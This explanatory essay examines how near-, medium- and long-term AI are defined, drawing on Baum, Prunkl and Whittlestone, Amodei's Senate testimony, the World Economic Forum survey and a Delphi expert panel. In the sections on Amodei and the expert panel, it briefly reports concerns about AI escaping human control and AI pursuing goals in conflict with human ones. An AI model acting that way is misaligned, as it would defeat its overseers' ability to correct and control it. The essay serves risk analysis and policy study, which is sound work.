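# Near-term, medium-term and long-term AI: how the terms are defined and why the choice matters

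## What do near-term, medium-term and long-term AI mean, and where do the terms come from?

Near-term, medium-term and long-term AI are labels for successive classes of artificial intelligence, with no agreed boundaries between them. Researchers, officials and journalists use the labels to sort AI systems and the related risks, research and policies. Near-term AI usually means systems that people already use or soon will, such as self-driving cars or the scoring software that raises concerns about bias. Long-term AI usually means machines that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Medium-term AI is anything between the two, and few writers have tried to define it further.

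A speaker who warns of "long-term AI risk" may mean at least three things. The danger may be decades away, it may come from a very capable system, whenever somebody builds one, or the speaker may be admitting that it is speculative. Someone who expects a very capable system within three years will accept the second meaning but reject the first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the arguments of speakers in the AI-risk debate into chains of reasoning, lists distance and speculation as separate reasons for giving AI doom little weight. The first argument is that catastrophe is too far away to take priority over present harms. The second is that the scenarios rest on unknown mechanisms, so nobody can give them a meaningful probability. A convincing forecast of an early date would answer the first argument but not the second.

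### Basic concepts

A narrow AI system handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Human-level AI would match people across most or all intellectual tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common name for much the same thing. Superintelligence would go well beyond human-level AI. Most writers who define long-term AI by what it can do start it at AGI, but they disagree about what AGI is.

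Researchers define AGI differently. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares these definitions and rejects both, largely because human thinking is not itself general and so is a poor standard for generality.

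Whether a given system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based only on performance. It failed under those based on psychometric tests, on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, or on a ladder of capability levels. It was undecided under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may well have changed since. The disagreement still matters to anyone who wants the long term to begin at AGI, because whether it has begun can depend on which definition of AGI they use.

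Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system is general. A collection of narrow systems that put most of the workforce out of a job would qualify. An AGI would not qualify while its makers kept it in a laboratory.

A cut-off is the point on a scale where one term ends and the next begins, such as ten years from now or human-level performance. It is a choice, so it can be useless but hardly false. A forecast is a claim about when something will happen or how likely it is, and events can prove it wrong. "Long-term AI means AGI" is a cut-off and "AGI is decades away" is a forecast, but people often treat the second as if it followed from the first.

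Forecasts also depend on definitions. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts' median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. The survey described this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour sounds like nearly the same event, but the date at which experts gave it even odds was 2116.

### How the two-part division arose

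The split between researchers focused on near-term AI and those focused on long-term AI is older than the terms. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces it to the first decades of the field, when researchers such as I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon think at a human level. The predictions failed, funding and interest declined, and most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked, while a minority kept pursuing general intelligence.

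An early institutional use of the labels was a 2008 panel on "long-term AI futures", convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Horvitz (2014), who commissioned the panel as the society's president, recalls in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that it had three teams. One studied the near term, another studied long-term outcomes, which were already described as "more speculative", and the third studied law and ethics.

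In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) say that the long-term team examined the hopes and fears of lay people and science-fiction writers, such as runaway self-improvement and the loss of control over machines. The panel was sceptical of these hopes and fears and recommended turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Yet the shorter-term team's list included malware that learns and reasons about its victims, which nobody had yet attempted, as far as the chairs knew. "Shorter-term" here seems to have meant problems that researchers could start working on, whether or not the problems existed yet.

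AI researchers' opinions shifted within about five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that in 2009 the mood favored careful study without much urgency, and reports that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. He attributes this mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. That spring, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used a three-part division in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent. Their near-term example was autonomous weapons, which militaries were then considering. Their medium-term example was an economic transformation that would bring both wealth and dislocation. Further ahead, they saw machines that surpass people and improve their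 own design. They did not define the three periods, and they chose the examples for different reasons. Autonomous weapons were close, the economic transformation would have large effects, and self-improving machines were included because of what they could do.

A year later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided its research agenda into only short-term and long-term priorities. An open letter based on it drew nearly 7,000 signatures. AI's effect on the economy, which the newspaper article co-signed by Russell and Tegmark had called medium-term, was now the first short-term priority. This need not mean that they had changed their minds, because the article was classifying when the effect would occur, while the agenda was classifying when to do the research that should prepare for it. The long-term section uses its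 label in another way. It starts from the goal of building systems that learn with humanlike breadth and surpass people in most cognitive tasks, but the research it lists is for the present day. Verification, which means proving that a system satisfies a formal specification, appears under both headings.

By 2016 the US government was using both labels. A White House report on AI that year placed general AI at least decades away and advised that "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI" should have little effect on current policy. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the report at length. Long-term worries were also facing a backlash. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *The New York Times* that these worries distracted from the discrimination that machine-learning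 systems were already producing.

Baum called the two sides futurists and presentists. In Baum's summary, futurists claim that "attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI", while presentists claim that it "should go to existing and near-term AI". Baum adds that this is a generalisation and that some experts accept both claims.

The claims work well enough as definitions of the two camps, because they sort people by what they want others to focus on. A presentist can believe that AGI is coming soon without contradiction. But the claims are circular as definitions of near-term and long-term AI, since each contains the term it would have to explain. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, defines both terms in its summary of the paper. It defines near-term AI by a rough date, as AI that exists or that someone could build "within a small number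 of years", and long-term AI by ability, as mainly AI that could equal or exceed human cognition.

### Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions

Definitions of near-term and long-term AI often mix when an issue arises with how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected the phrases that researchers in AI ethics and policy had used to define the two terms and asked what each phrase measured. Their clearest case is Brundage, in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a careers guide from 2017. Brundage defines short-term issues as those "society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars and algorithmic bias. Long-term issues are those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on when an issue arises, and the second on what sort of AI causes it. If a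 much more advanced system appeared next month and immediately caused problems, they would be both short-term and long-term issues.

Brundage called the distinction "not very solid" because the long-term issues might arrive sooner than many expected. He kept it as a preliminary way to sort the issues, one that matched a common view at the time that human-level AI was unlikely very soon but would have lasting effects if it came.

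Other authors combine time with different criteria. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, describe short-term challenges as immediate or imminent and longer-term concerns as "less certain", so they define the first by date and the second by degree of confidence. The legal scholar Edward Parson and his co-authors contrast applications that exist or are about to exist with the existential risks of extreme AI advances, so they define the long term by how severe the harm could be.

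From such phrases Prunkl and Whittlestone draw four dimensions:

- **Capabilities.** Work can concern the systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts.** It can look at the immediate effects of AI on society or at effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty.** It can keep to issues that people understand fairly well or take on more speculative ones.
- **Extremity.** It can consider effects of every size or give priority to those that may be very large.

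They treat capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity as continuous, so anyone who draws a sharp line between near-term and long-term has to choose where to put it. In their view, capabilities and impacts are rival interpretations of what "near-term" might mean, and they go on to plot one against the other. They think certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons a researcher might have for choosing one topic over another. This seems right for extremity, since a very large disaster can happen tomorrow and nobody would call it long-term because of its size. It is less obvious for certainty, because the 2009 panel and its successors so readily paired "long-term" with "speculative".

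The comparison quotes only five works, all from 2017 to 2019 and by people who knew one another's writing. It uses one phrase from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh as evidence for two dimensions, and no author in the set defines "near-term" by extremity. It establishes that careful writers mix the dimensions, but not how often. The agenda of Russell and colleagues and the 2014 newspaper article, two works outside the five, follow the same pattern, which suggests that the five are not unusual.

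Mixing these meanings can confuse an argument. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who responded to Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence by citing survey data showing that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed an early date. Etzioni had disputed the timing of a danger that Bostrom had described by its capability and scale.

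### Baum's six dimensions

Baum returned to the problem in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), because he wanted to know whether presentists and futurists might both care about a period in between, and for that he had to say what the period was. He lists six dimensions. By date, the near term runs from year A to year B, the medium term from B to C and the long term from C to D; he leaves the letters blank. By feasibility, near-term AI is what developers can already build and long-term AI is what would be hardest to achieve. By certainty, the scale runs from what clearly can be built to what is most speculative. By capability, it runs from the least able systems to the most able. By impact, it runs from the mildest effects on the society of the time to the most extreme, and by urgency from the most pressing matters to the least. The medium term takes the middle of each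 scale. Baum marks the near-term ends of the last two with "arguably", and he thinks there may be no one correct choice among the six. (His own definition uses feasibility for the near term and capability for the long.)

The two lists appeared within months of each other and overlap less than their vocabulary suggests.

| Baum, 2020 | Prunkl and Whittlestone | Where the two part ways |
|---|---|---|
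| Date | Impacts, in part | Baum dates a period of AI; Prunkl and Whittlestone date the effects and have no scale for when a system arrives |
| Feasibility | No separate dimension | "Current" systems sit at the low end of capabilities, with no measure of how hard the next ones are to build |
| Certainty | Certainty | Baum asks how sure it is that anyone can build the system; Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how well people understand the issue |
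| Capability | Capabilities | Close match |
| Impact | Extremity | Both concern the size of the effect |
| Urgency | No separate dimension | Prunkl and Whittlestone mention urgency only as something that follows from beliefs about the pace of progress |
| No separate dimension | Impacts, in part | How far into the future effects reach; Baum discusses lasting effects but keeps them out of his scale |

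Baum's list uses "impact" to mean how large the effects are, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity, while their own "impacts" refers to how far ahead the effects lie. A reader who matches the two lists by name will therefore pair a size with a time. An effect on society has a size, a starting date and a duration, and neither list gives each of these its own scale.

Baum's list is more useful for classifying AI systems, mainly because it separates when a system arrives from how hard it is to build. Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote about research priorities, for which a scale of feasibility would have added little. Neither list includes tractability, or how hard a problem is to fix, which newer writers care about. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, cites Prunkl and Whittlestone's warning about the near-term and long-term labels but still uses the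 pair, and adds tractability to it. It divides safety into "proximate" risks, which are near-term and relatively tractable, and "structural" risks, which are longer-term, cross borders and are difficult to address once they have emerged. Tractability would be a seventh dimension, because feasibility in Baum's sense is about building the AI.

### Why the terms depend on when someone speaks

Baum warns that his three terms apply from the vantage point of 2019–2020, when he was writing, and that what they cover can change over time. The other definitions also depend on when they were written, and most contain the word "today" or "current". Brundage wrote of AI "much more advanced than it is today" in 2017. His guide also asks what might follow if AI systems could one day generate language and images designed to persuade particular groups of people. An ordinary chatbot in 2026 can write such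 text on request. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the state of various sectors in five to ten years as an example of medium-term impact. Counted from 2020, that means 2025 to 2030, so the AI now at work in those sectors can correctly be called medium-term from the standpoint of their paper and near-term from the standpoint of December 2026.

Some definitions of long-term AI use a cut-off that moves with the present, such as "more than ten years away" or "more advanced than today's systems". Under these definitions long-term AI can never arrive, because any system that arrives is by then near-term. Other definitions use a fixed cut-off that can be reached, such as human-level AI, which is the same standard in 2016 and 2026 if everyone agrees on one definition of it. The passage of time doesn't change which systems are above a fixed cut-off, but it can make "long-term" a misleading name for them,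 since the name still suggests a distant date.

Old advice is therefore hard to apply today. The 2016 White House report gave long-term concerns little weight in current policy and also put general AI at least decades away. If the advice depended on that estimate, it weakens with every forecast that brings the date closer. But the report also argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near-to-medium term whether or not the concerns were justified. That argument does not depend on a date, and a reader in 2026 has to judge it by asking whether the policies would still be almost the same in both cases.

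## Where do definitions by date put the boundaries?

The simplest way to separate the three terms is by date. Baum's scheme does this with years A, B and C, but he didn't assign values to the letters, so anyone who uses it has to choose when the near term ends (B) and when the medium term ends (C). In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, he noted that dates were less common than other criteria in the debate between presentists and futurists. His one example of their use was Etzioni's dismissal of long-term AI as unlikely within 25 years. Dafoe and Russell replied that more distant events can still be worth caring about.

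Dates appear more often in testimony, surveys and government planning, where somebody has to tell others which years to consider. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), the head of the AI company Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that medium-term risks were two to three years away. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) puts boundaries at 2028 and 2036. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about a single five-year period.

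Several official bodies use a fixed year, 2030, instead of a number of years. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, includes the same scenarios, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeats the 2030 horizon in its summary of the review. In Britain, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the government's science office, GO-Science, is meant to give all departments one baseline. The Indian government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) instead contain an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps, so the labels apply to government actions rather than to AI development.

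The most distant boundary comes from research on lasting effects. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that the "far future" starts 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology.

| Source | Year | Boundary | What the date applies to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2026 | Immediate term is 2026, short-to-medium term runs to 2028, long term to 2036 | Global risks of all kinds | Balancing current crises against longer-term priorities |
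| Amodei | 2023 | Medium term is two to three years away | Risks from AI | Getting legislators to prepare for systems that did not exist yet |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2026 | 2030 | Progress in AI | A baseline for policy |
| GO-Science | Updated since 2024 | 2030 | AI and its effects | A shared baseline for the British government |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2026 | Five years, to September 2030 | Harm from AI | Ranking 24 risks |
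| Prunkl and Whittlestone | 2020 | Medium-term impact is five to ten years away | The state of various sectors | Mapping research priorities |
| Etzioni | 2016 | 25 years | The arrival of superhuman AI | Arguing that it deserves little attention yet |
| *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* | 2022 | Far future begins about 100 years after a decision | Lasting effects of AI | Choosing which effects to study |

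Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident in 2034, eight years from now. The World Economic Forum would class that as long term, while Prunkl and Whittlestone's example would put it in the medium term. The accident would fall well within the 25 years that Etzioni thought worth planning for, but Saeri's panel would not have considered it.

Some of this variation is harmless, because people with different jobs need different dates. A legislature that takes years to pass and enforce a law has to look further ahead than an engineer preparing the next release. But the dates also apply to different things. A system deployed this year is near-term by its deployment date, but it also has long-term impacts if its effects last a century. A date therefore defines little unless the speaker also says what is supposed to happen by then.

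### Amodei's medium term, three years on

In testimony on 25 July 2023, Amodei sorted the risks of AI into three "buckets". Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, came from systems that already existed or were about to appear. Medium-term risks were "those we will face in two to three years". Long-term risks concerned where AI was "ultimately going", towards more autonomous systems that are harder to control and could, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole.

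In Amodei's testimony, only the medium term has a date. The short term is defined by what exists and the long term by what systems can do. He had been plainer about this at a conference two weeks earlier. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he tied the long-term risks there to "agency", meaning that a model can do things and not just produce text. He also conceded in the testimony that some concerns, such as AI's effect on employment, don't belong to a single period and probably take a different form in each.

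Amodei expected AI to become much better at science and engineering by 2025 or 2026, and expected this to let a wider range of people cause large-scale destruction. He was most worried about biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to test whether models could supply the expert knowledge an attacker lacks. The models of 2023 supplied some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that, without safeguards, models would supply the rest within two to three years.

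He based the date on what he called a straightforward extrapolation. He described the power of an AI system as roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. That range is too wide to identify a particular year, so the "two to three" probably came more from a judgement of how far the models of 2023 were from being dangerous.

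The period ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and has now passed. Two months before it began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models had needed. These protections make it harder to steal the model or to get its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 required them, though it had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, made the same point in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

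A company's confirmation of its own chief executive's forecast is weak evidence, but other developers reached a similar position. The press release for the international safety report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. On the more general forecast that AI would improve quickly, GO-Science writes that capabilities have "advanced dramatically" since 2023.

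Amodei was about right on when developers would stop being able to dismiss the danger. Their precautions don't settle whether models can do what he feared. Ho and Berg (2025) took up this question for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a few weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. A model may answer hard questions about biology without enabling a beginner to complete anything in a laboratory. Amodei's forecast also applied only if safeguards were missing, and the companies added them. If no attack follows, that will be weak evidence against him, since he may have been right about the models and the safeguards may have worked.

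The undated long term has been a less useful label. In 2023 Amodei wrote that most AI systems "merely converse with users". By the end of 2026, systems that browse the web, write software and run it had become ordinary products. If the long term begins with systems that can act, it began in about the same years as the medium term. This affects his advice to approach long-term risks indirectly, by working on more imminent ones as practice. He based that advice on the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks, but agents are no longer abstract or distant.

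Other writers adopted the three periods without the date. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses them to argue that loosening AI rules weakens national security at every horizon. Abiri moves cybersecurity, which Amodei had listed among the medium-term dangers, into the near term, but keeps biological weapons in the medium term and general AI that escapes human control in the long term. If Abiri's medium term is as long as Amodei's, the biological danger moves from 2025 or 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Perhaps Abiri thinks the danger has been slower to arrive than Amodei expected, but a reader can't tell from the label "medium term", which both texts use.

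### The World Economic Forum's jump from 30th to fifth

The World Economic Forum asks people in its network each year which global risks worry them, and in the latest survey AI moved further between the two horizons than any other risk. The Forum collected 1,564 answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 of them. The respondents come from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. Their expertise varies, and most were presumably not chosen for knowing about AI.

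The survey lists 33 risks, from inflation to infectious disease. Respondents scored how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7, and 1,105 of them scored at least one risk. The Forum ranked the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

Respondents seem to think that AI will do more harm in 2036 than in 2028. The World Economic Forum reports that AI had one of the largest increases in severity score between the two dates. Part of AI's rise in the ranking could still come from other risks falling. Geoeconomic confrontation, which covers sanctions, trade restrictions and similar pressure between states, drops from first place to 19th, which moves other risks up.

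The low rank over two years is harder to interpret. The Forum suggests that respondents may see the danger as still relatively distant, or as part of other, more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Misinformation and disinformation ranks second over two years, and the Forum notes that AI helps to spread it. If respondents counted AI-written propaganda there, the AI heading would cover mostly the unfamiliar and distant harms that fit under no other heading, and part of the jump would come from how the survey divides its list. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

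AI ranks eighth for 2026 in the same survey, but that rank comes from a different question. The three ranks together are therefore not evidence that respondents expect trouble this year, calm until 2028 and then trouble again. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis, and the Forum counted the picks. AI got 4%, or about 50 people. That was enough for eighth place because most risks got very few votes, but 50 people have little effect on an average taken over a thousand scores.

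It is also unclear what "over ten years" meant to respondents. If the ten years include the first two, a risk cannot be less severe over the longer period than over the shorter one. Yet the average for geoeconomic confrontation went down. Many respondents probably pictured the world around 2036, and the Forum writes of the top risk "for 2036". A cut-off date can therefore be ambiguous, because a risk that comes and goes may be severe at some point by 2036 but not in 2036.

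The survey also doesn't cover the years between its two horizons, so a respondent who expects the worst in 2029 would give much the same scores as one who expects it in 2035. The labels can also change when the technology doesn't. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) describes geoeconomic confrontation as having gone from "a long-term concern, to short term reality" in its respondents' eyes. If AI makes the same shift in a future edition, the cause could be a change in AI or a change in the respondents.

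### Why a panel of 272 experts looked five years ahead

Saeri and colleagues used one horizon and explained why they chose it. Their study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of everyone's answers and reasons between rounds. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

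The researchers chose five years because they wanted a period short enough for the panel to draw on trends it could already observe, but long enough to include plausible sudden advances in what AI can do or how widely people use it. They thought three years risked tying the panel too closely to current capabilities, and that ten to fifteen years would add a good deal of uncertainty without clearly making the findings more useful for action. The study's advisers and six people who tried out the survey agreed that five years was appropriate.

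These reasons are sensible, but they are about things other than time: capability in the case against three years, and certainty and usefulness in the case against ten to fifteen. The researchers wanted to consider systems somewhat beyond today's that people could still make informed guesses about, and they chose a number of years to match. That number depends on how fast AI improves, so the same reasons might have led them to choose ten years if progress were slower, or two if it were faster.

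The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each member rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts.

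Without new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by September 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation got 18%. With pragmatic efforts, dangerous capabilities and weapons both fell to about 12%, and three other risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

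The estimates are high partly because a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after finding that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They point out that in forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe could mean something like 800 million deaths, forecasters put the chance at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The percentages are more useful for comparing risks than as odds of disaster.

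Even so, the panel's answers don't fit the usual sorting of risks into periods. Amodei had placed loss of control over AI in the long term. The panel put the chance that AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones would cause a catastrophe within five years at about 17%, falling to 9% with pragmatic efforts. Anyone who calls this a long-term risk because of its kind, and then gives it less attention because the long term is far away, rejects most of that estimate without arguing against it.

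The two surveys overlapped in September 2025. The Forum's respondents ranked AI near the bottom of their list of risks over two years, while Saeri's panel saw a serious prospect of catastrophe from AI over five. These results may not conflict. Saeri's panel works professionally on AI risk and compared AI risks only with one another, not with inflation or war. The gap could come from the three extra years, the choice of people or the questions. Saeri's panel answered for only one horizon, so its results can't show how much the horizon mattered. The Forum's respondents answered for two, and the horizon made a large difference to their answers.

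### How useful are the dates?

Amodei's testimony is the best example of why dates are useful. He defined the medium term as "two to three years", so anyone can now check what he expected of it. His long-term expectations can't be checked in the same way. The forecast matters more here than the cut-off, since "two to three years" would have been just as clear a boundary without a prediction. But a clear boundary leads people to make predictions that can fail. If Amodei had spoken only of "more advanced systems", his supporters could have kept postponing the danger by a year without anyone noticing.

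A shared date also lets people who have never met plan for the same time. GO-Science wants its scenarios to do this, and calls them a baseline for "cross-government thinking". If the health ministry plans for 2030 and the defence ministry for "the medium term", nobody can tell whether their plans are compatible.

A fixed end year keeps a period from moving with the present, but the period gets shorter as that year approaches. British officials used 2030 in a report published in April 2024, when 2030 was almost six years away, and kept that year when they updated the report. By December 2026, little more than three years remain before 2030 begins. A measure that takes four years to prepare was realistic when the first report came out but is now too late. Anyone who plans by a fixed year has to keep checking whether enough time is left, and eventually has to choose a new year.

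Either boundary is arbitrary, because nothing in particular happens to AI after five years or in 2030. This is acceptable in surveys, which need some horizon and can use any reasonable one, as long as readers don't assume that something changes at the cutoff. It does more damage when money or attention depends on which side of the line a risk falls on. A danger expected in 2031 is barely less pressing than one expected in 2030, but every plan that stops at 2030 leaves it out.

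More basically, a date does not specify what the technology will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats all four of the OECD's scenarios as plausible for 2030. In the slowest, progress stalls after 2025, and AI can quickly do a range of tasks that would take people hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of human help. At the other end, the Australian summary says AI could "accelerate dramatically" by the same year. The full British document, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, has five scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". A safety test designed for the AI of 2030 would have to suit all of these scenarios.

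## Can the boundaries be drawn by what AI can do and what can already be built?

Defining the periods by date leaves open what AI will be like in each one, so some writers define them by the technology instead. One measure is feasibility, or how far developers can build a system with existing techniques. Another is capability, or what a system can do, regardless of the date or whether anyone uses it.

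Capability and feasibility tend to go together, because the most capable systems are usually the hardest to build. But a robot that could tidy any stranger's kitchen has proved far harder to build than a program that beats every human at chess, even though an ordinary twelve-year-old can do the robot's job. Someone sorting the two by feasibility in 1995 would have called the chess program near-term, although it would be the more advanced system when compared with the best people.

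In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum defines near-term AI by whether it can already be built and long-term AI by what it can do. Near-term AI exists or is under active development "with a clear path to being built and deployed", while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. He considered defining long-term AI as AI with large, transformative effects, but the AI of 2020 arguably had such effects already.

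The near term and the long term can overlap because they are defined by different measures. If developers had a clear path to human-level AI, it would be near-term by what can be built and long-term by what it can do, with no medium term in between. Baum saw that this could happen, since some of the forecasts he collected put such AI only a few years away. Whether it has happened depends on what counts as a clear path.

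### Readiness levels and the "clear path"

Engineers grade feasibility with technology readiness levels, which NASA began to develop in the 1970s. The usual scale runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles that a technology would rely on. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. A planner could put the near term at levels 7 to 9 and the long term at levels 1 to 3, though the scale does not require this.

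The technology readiness scale suits equipment with one job, such as a heat shield, but AI systems often have many. In *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo therefore graded each technology several times, for narrower and broader versions of its task. A voice assistant with a fixed set of commands was by then a finished product, but one that could handle any request was still a research problem. Anyone grading the feasibility of an AI system first has to specify how much it must be able to do.

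A readiness level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach, and a technology can stay at level 4 for decades. Baum's "clear path" is a judgement about that difficulty. He admits that "clear" is vague, and so are "major" and "straightforward", which he uses to explain it.

OpenAI's plan to automate its own research is a good test. In autumn 2025 the company announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on time. The company uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

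The intern passes Baum's test, at least in hindsight. The automated researcher is a harder case. In its favour, OpenAI's coding agents, which write and run software on their own, have improved quickly at longer tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they finished 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If an automated researcher is the same agent able to work for longer, it is fairly clear how to build one.

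It may need something else, though. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. In the six months before the September report, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Outside testers also find models weakest at judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its latest results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. When models were asked to design a new evaluation for METR, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In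 another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, while nobody can check so quickly whether a research direction was a good choice.

If developers need a new method to train judgement, the path includes the sort of breakthrough that Baum's definition rules out. OpenAI also writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement, which matters because Baum's path has to lead to deployment. On this evidence, the automated researcher is not yet near-term in his sense. But calling a path clear means forecasting how the research will go, and someone who expects judgement to improve along with everything else could read the same figures and disagree.

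The criterion also relies on breakthroughs being slow and unpredictable, which was a safe assumption while only people made them. If AI systems do much of the research, a system that still needs two breakthroughs may arrive sooner than one that needs only three years of ordinary engineering.

### Where the capability scales put the threshold

AGI, the usual cut-off for the long term, can mean several different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes it as a family of related concepts. The report's own definition is a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Other definitions measure different things, and how far models in late 2026 are from AGI depends on which one is used.

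*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems against people on five levels above "no AI". An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the first general level, emerging AGI. The second, competent AGI, is the closest to what earlier writers meant by AGI, so it is the natural place for a cut-off.

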